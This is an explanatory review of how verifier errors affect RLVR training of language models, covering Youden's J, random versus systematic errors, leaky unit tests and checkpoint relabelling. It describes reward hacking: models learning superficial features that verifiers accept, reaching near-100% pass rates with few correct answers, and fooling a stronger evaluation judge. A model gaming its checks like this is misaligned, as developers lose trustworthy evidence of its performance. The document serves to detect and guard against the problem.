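| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | 58.7% | 60.0% |

In the last row, the model loses almost all of its ability, but its pass rate rises. When J is negative, the verifier is more likely to accept an invalid response than a valid one, so a model that produces more invalid responses passes more often. The model with the highest pass rate in the table, 74.4%, had barely improved.

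Of the two verifiers with a J of 0.3, the one that made only false rejections led to accuracy 1.4 points higher than the one that made only false acceptances. Rad and colleagues' formula for the late stages of training predicts the opposite order, though they say the result supports it. The division by the standard deviation explains the result better. At the starting accuracy, the verifier that makes only false rejections passes few responses, so its rewards vary less and the division enlarges its signal more. Its signal is about 2.3 times as strong as the other verifier's in large groups, and about 1.25 times as strong in groups of eight, the size used here. By the same calculation, the two signals are equally strong at a base rate of 50%, and above that false acceptances should do less harm than false rejections. So the extra harm from random false acceptances may be limited to problems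 that the model usually fails.

None of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one in 1,410 steps. This is consistent with the prediction that they eventually would, but doesn't establish it. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that accuracy then settles at a level that depends on J, so extra training would not close the gap.

### How much random error training tolerates

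Some training runs tolerate a lot of noise. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which leaves an overall J of only 0.2. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with correct rewards. In the same study, however, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory therefore predicts slower learning without collapse.

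The difference seems to depend on what the model could do before training. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that models withstand bad rewards on the kinds of task they are already good at, and that Llama-3.1-8B gains nothing meaningful from such rewards in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards, with a J of 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. But Qwen may have already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could fill in the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used freshly generated calculations instead, random rewards brought marginal and unstable gains, and reversed rewards led to rapid collapse, much as the sign of J predicts.

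How the errors are distributed also matters. According to figures that Gupta and Joshi take from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than two points, whereas reversing the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. Zhu and Kang dispute the more optimistic claims in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). They found that data described as entirely mislabelled contained correct labels, and that training on answers that really were wrong left models 8–10% worse than training on clean data. Their wrong labels came from a model's own mistakes, so they were far from random.

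If the errors are random and J is positive, developers can partly correct for them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates both error rates from a small labelled sample and uses them to adjust the training signal. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics, but found no test of this kind of correction against errors that a model had learned to exploit.

### Errors that a model can learn to bring about

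An error is *random* if it depends only on whether the response is valid, and *systematic* if it depends on some other property of the response, such as its form. A model can learn to cause systematic errors but not random ones, because nothing it does makes random errors more likely.

Suppose a verifier accepts every valid response and also every response with some superficial feature, which is rare at first. Training rewards both. If the feature is easier to learn than the task, 1,000 responses might change like this:

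| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 200 | 100 |
| Invalid, with the feature | 40 | 880 |
| Other invalid | 760 | 20 |
| Pass rate | 24% | 98% |
| FPR | 5% | 98% |
| J | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Precision | 83% | 10% |

The verifier applies the same rules throughout. Before training it looks excellent by every measure in this table, and afterwards it is useless.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect by training two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on long sums with decimals. They used an exact answer checker and added chosen errors to it. With the exact checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Moderate random errors and systematic false rejections mostly just delayed learning. Even a checker that at first rejected nearly all correct answers caused only a delay, because the models learned to put their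 answers in a form it accepted.

Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. In one setting, the FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so the model could learn nothing more from comparing them, and accuracy plateaued well below its potential. In other settings, accuracy collapsed. The pass rate would have suggested success each time, but Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for one plateau and 0.6% for one collapse, compared with 85.6% with the exact checker.

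Whether a run levelled off or collapsed depended mainly on how common the rewarded feature was at the start and whether responses with it tended to be better or worse than average. The verifier's initial error rates were a poor guide. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed one verifier's false acceptances to a smaller set of answers, its initial FPR fell, but training ended worse. This is consistent with Rad and colleagues' formula, which gives the direction of learning at each moment from J at that moment, because J at the start is a weak indicator of J at step 50.

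When the exact checker was used on one training step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the flawed verifier's false positive rate (FPR) usually rose to 1, because the models learned to combine the rewarded feature with correct reasoning. The pass rate could therefore be near 100% whether accuracy was good or terrible.

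*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, in general, developers can't detect the problem by studying the training run if the verdicts are their only evidence of correctness. Two cases can have the same verifier, with every accepted response correct in one and some wrong in the other. Training uses only the verdicts, so it proceeds identically in both cases, and the record of responses, rewards and internal adjustments has the same distribution. No analysis of that record can tell the cases apart. In practice, reading the responses can help because people bring outside knowledge to them.

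Moya and colleagues also built a task with a verifier that checked only part of each answer, and first trained a small model on a mixture that included wrong answers the verifier accepted. After reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test problems, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct. They then labelled a random quarter of the accepted responses during training and used the labels to make the errors among them less likely. This raised the share of correct responses to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% they got by labelling all accepted responses. The task made cheating unusually easy, so these results don't predict how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

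### Training on incomplete unit tests

Errors in real verifiers are systematic too, but a model does not necessarily learn to exploit them. The most careful test of this is Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which fixed its main analyses in advance. MBPP, a set of short programming problems, has about three tests per problem, and a later project added about 105 more for each. Zhang trained copies of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the problems, rewarding some for passing the original tests and others for passing the added ones, with five runs of 400 steps for each kind of reward. Zhang then scored all the copies with the added tests on 292 problems they had not trained on.

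| | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward during training | 8.37 points higher with the original tests |
| Accuracy on new problems | 0.20 points higher with the added tests (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74) |

The models trained on the original tests had training pass rates eight points higher, but Zhang found no detectable difference between the two versions on new problems. The small difference measured there favored the other version. Both versions improved on the starting model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems.

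The pass rate was already inflated before training, when 15.3% of the programs that the original tests accepted failed the added ones. The share was about 15% both early and late in training. Gupta and Joshi present the 15.3% as a share of faulty programs, but by Zhang's definition it is a share of accepted programs, which makes it one minus precision, not a false positive rate. The untrained models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes. Zhang found no sign that the model had settled on a trick. On the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 programs confirmed as faulty were different. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth in false acceptances, though for one of them the test was too weak to rule out a modest rise.

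Only 48% of the 2,821 accepted programs that failed the added tests were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the added tests or for reasons such as time limits.

Sampling 16 programs per problem before training was enough to predict where false acceptances would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about half of the false acceptances. This would have made the reward more accurate, but it would hardly have improved the model in this experiment.

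These results came from small models, short programs and brief training runs. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a less reassuring result. Adding programming problems with weak tests led to a sudden drop in test accuracy partway through training. In mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the rewards from a fine-tuned verifier with GPT-4o's grading of the same model's responses. The two stayed close for about 450 steps and then diverged sharply.

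### Measuring the verifier again

Training changes the model, so error rates measured beforehand describe the verifier's performance only on the earlier version. Even so, Gupta and Joshi found that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, makes the same criticism. A verifier can agree with people on ordinary behaviour but fail on the behaviour that training makes common.

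Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the FPR and FNR, or J with an interval, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, along with a trusted score beside the training reward. The 450-step case is a reason to add checkpoints in between. At each one, a team would:

1. Draw fresh responses from the current model, both to training problems and to problems it has not trained on.
2. Record the verdicts of the verifier used for training.
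3. Label a random sample of the accepted responses and another of the rejected ones by a trusted method that has played no part in the reward.
4. Weight the two samples by how common acceptance and rejection are, then estimate the base rate, TPR, FPR and J for that checkpoint alone.

Accepted responses are the most urgent to label. In the superficial-feature example, a sample of 50 accepted responses would contain about 42 valid ones before training and about five afterwards, which is enough to show the drop clearly. Estimating the TPR also requires labels for rejected responses. When the pass rate is 98%, a simple random sample of 100 responses would include only about two rejected ones, so the team has to sample them separately.

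A stronger model can do some of the labelling. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had three leading models regrade the responses that the training judge had scored, using the same prompts and criteria, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. Gupta and Joshi report that with a weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that had been credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But they also describe a study in which a model trained against one judge learned to produce answers that fooled the separate, stronger judge used for evaluation. So some of the labels at each checkpoint need to come from people, or from a check such as running the program on new tests.
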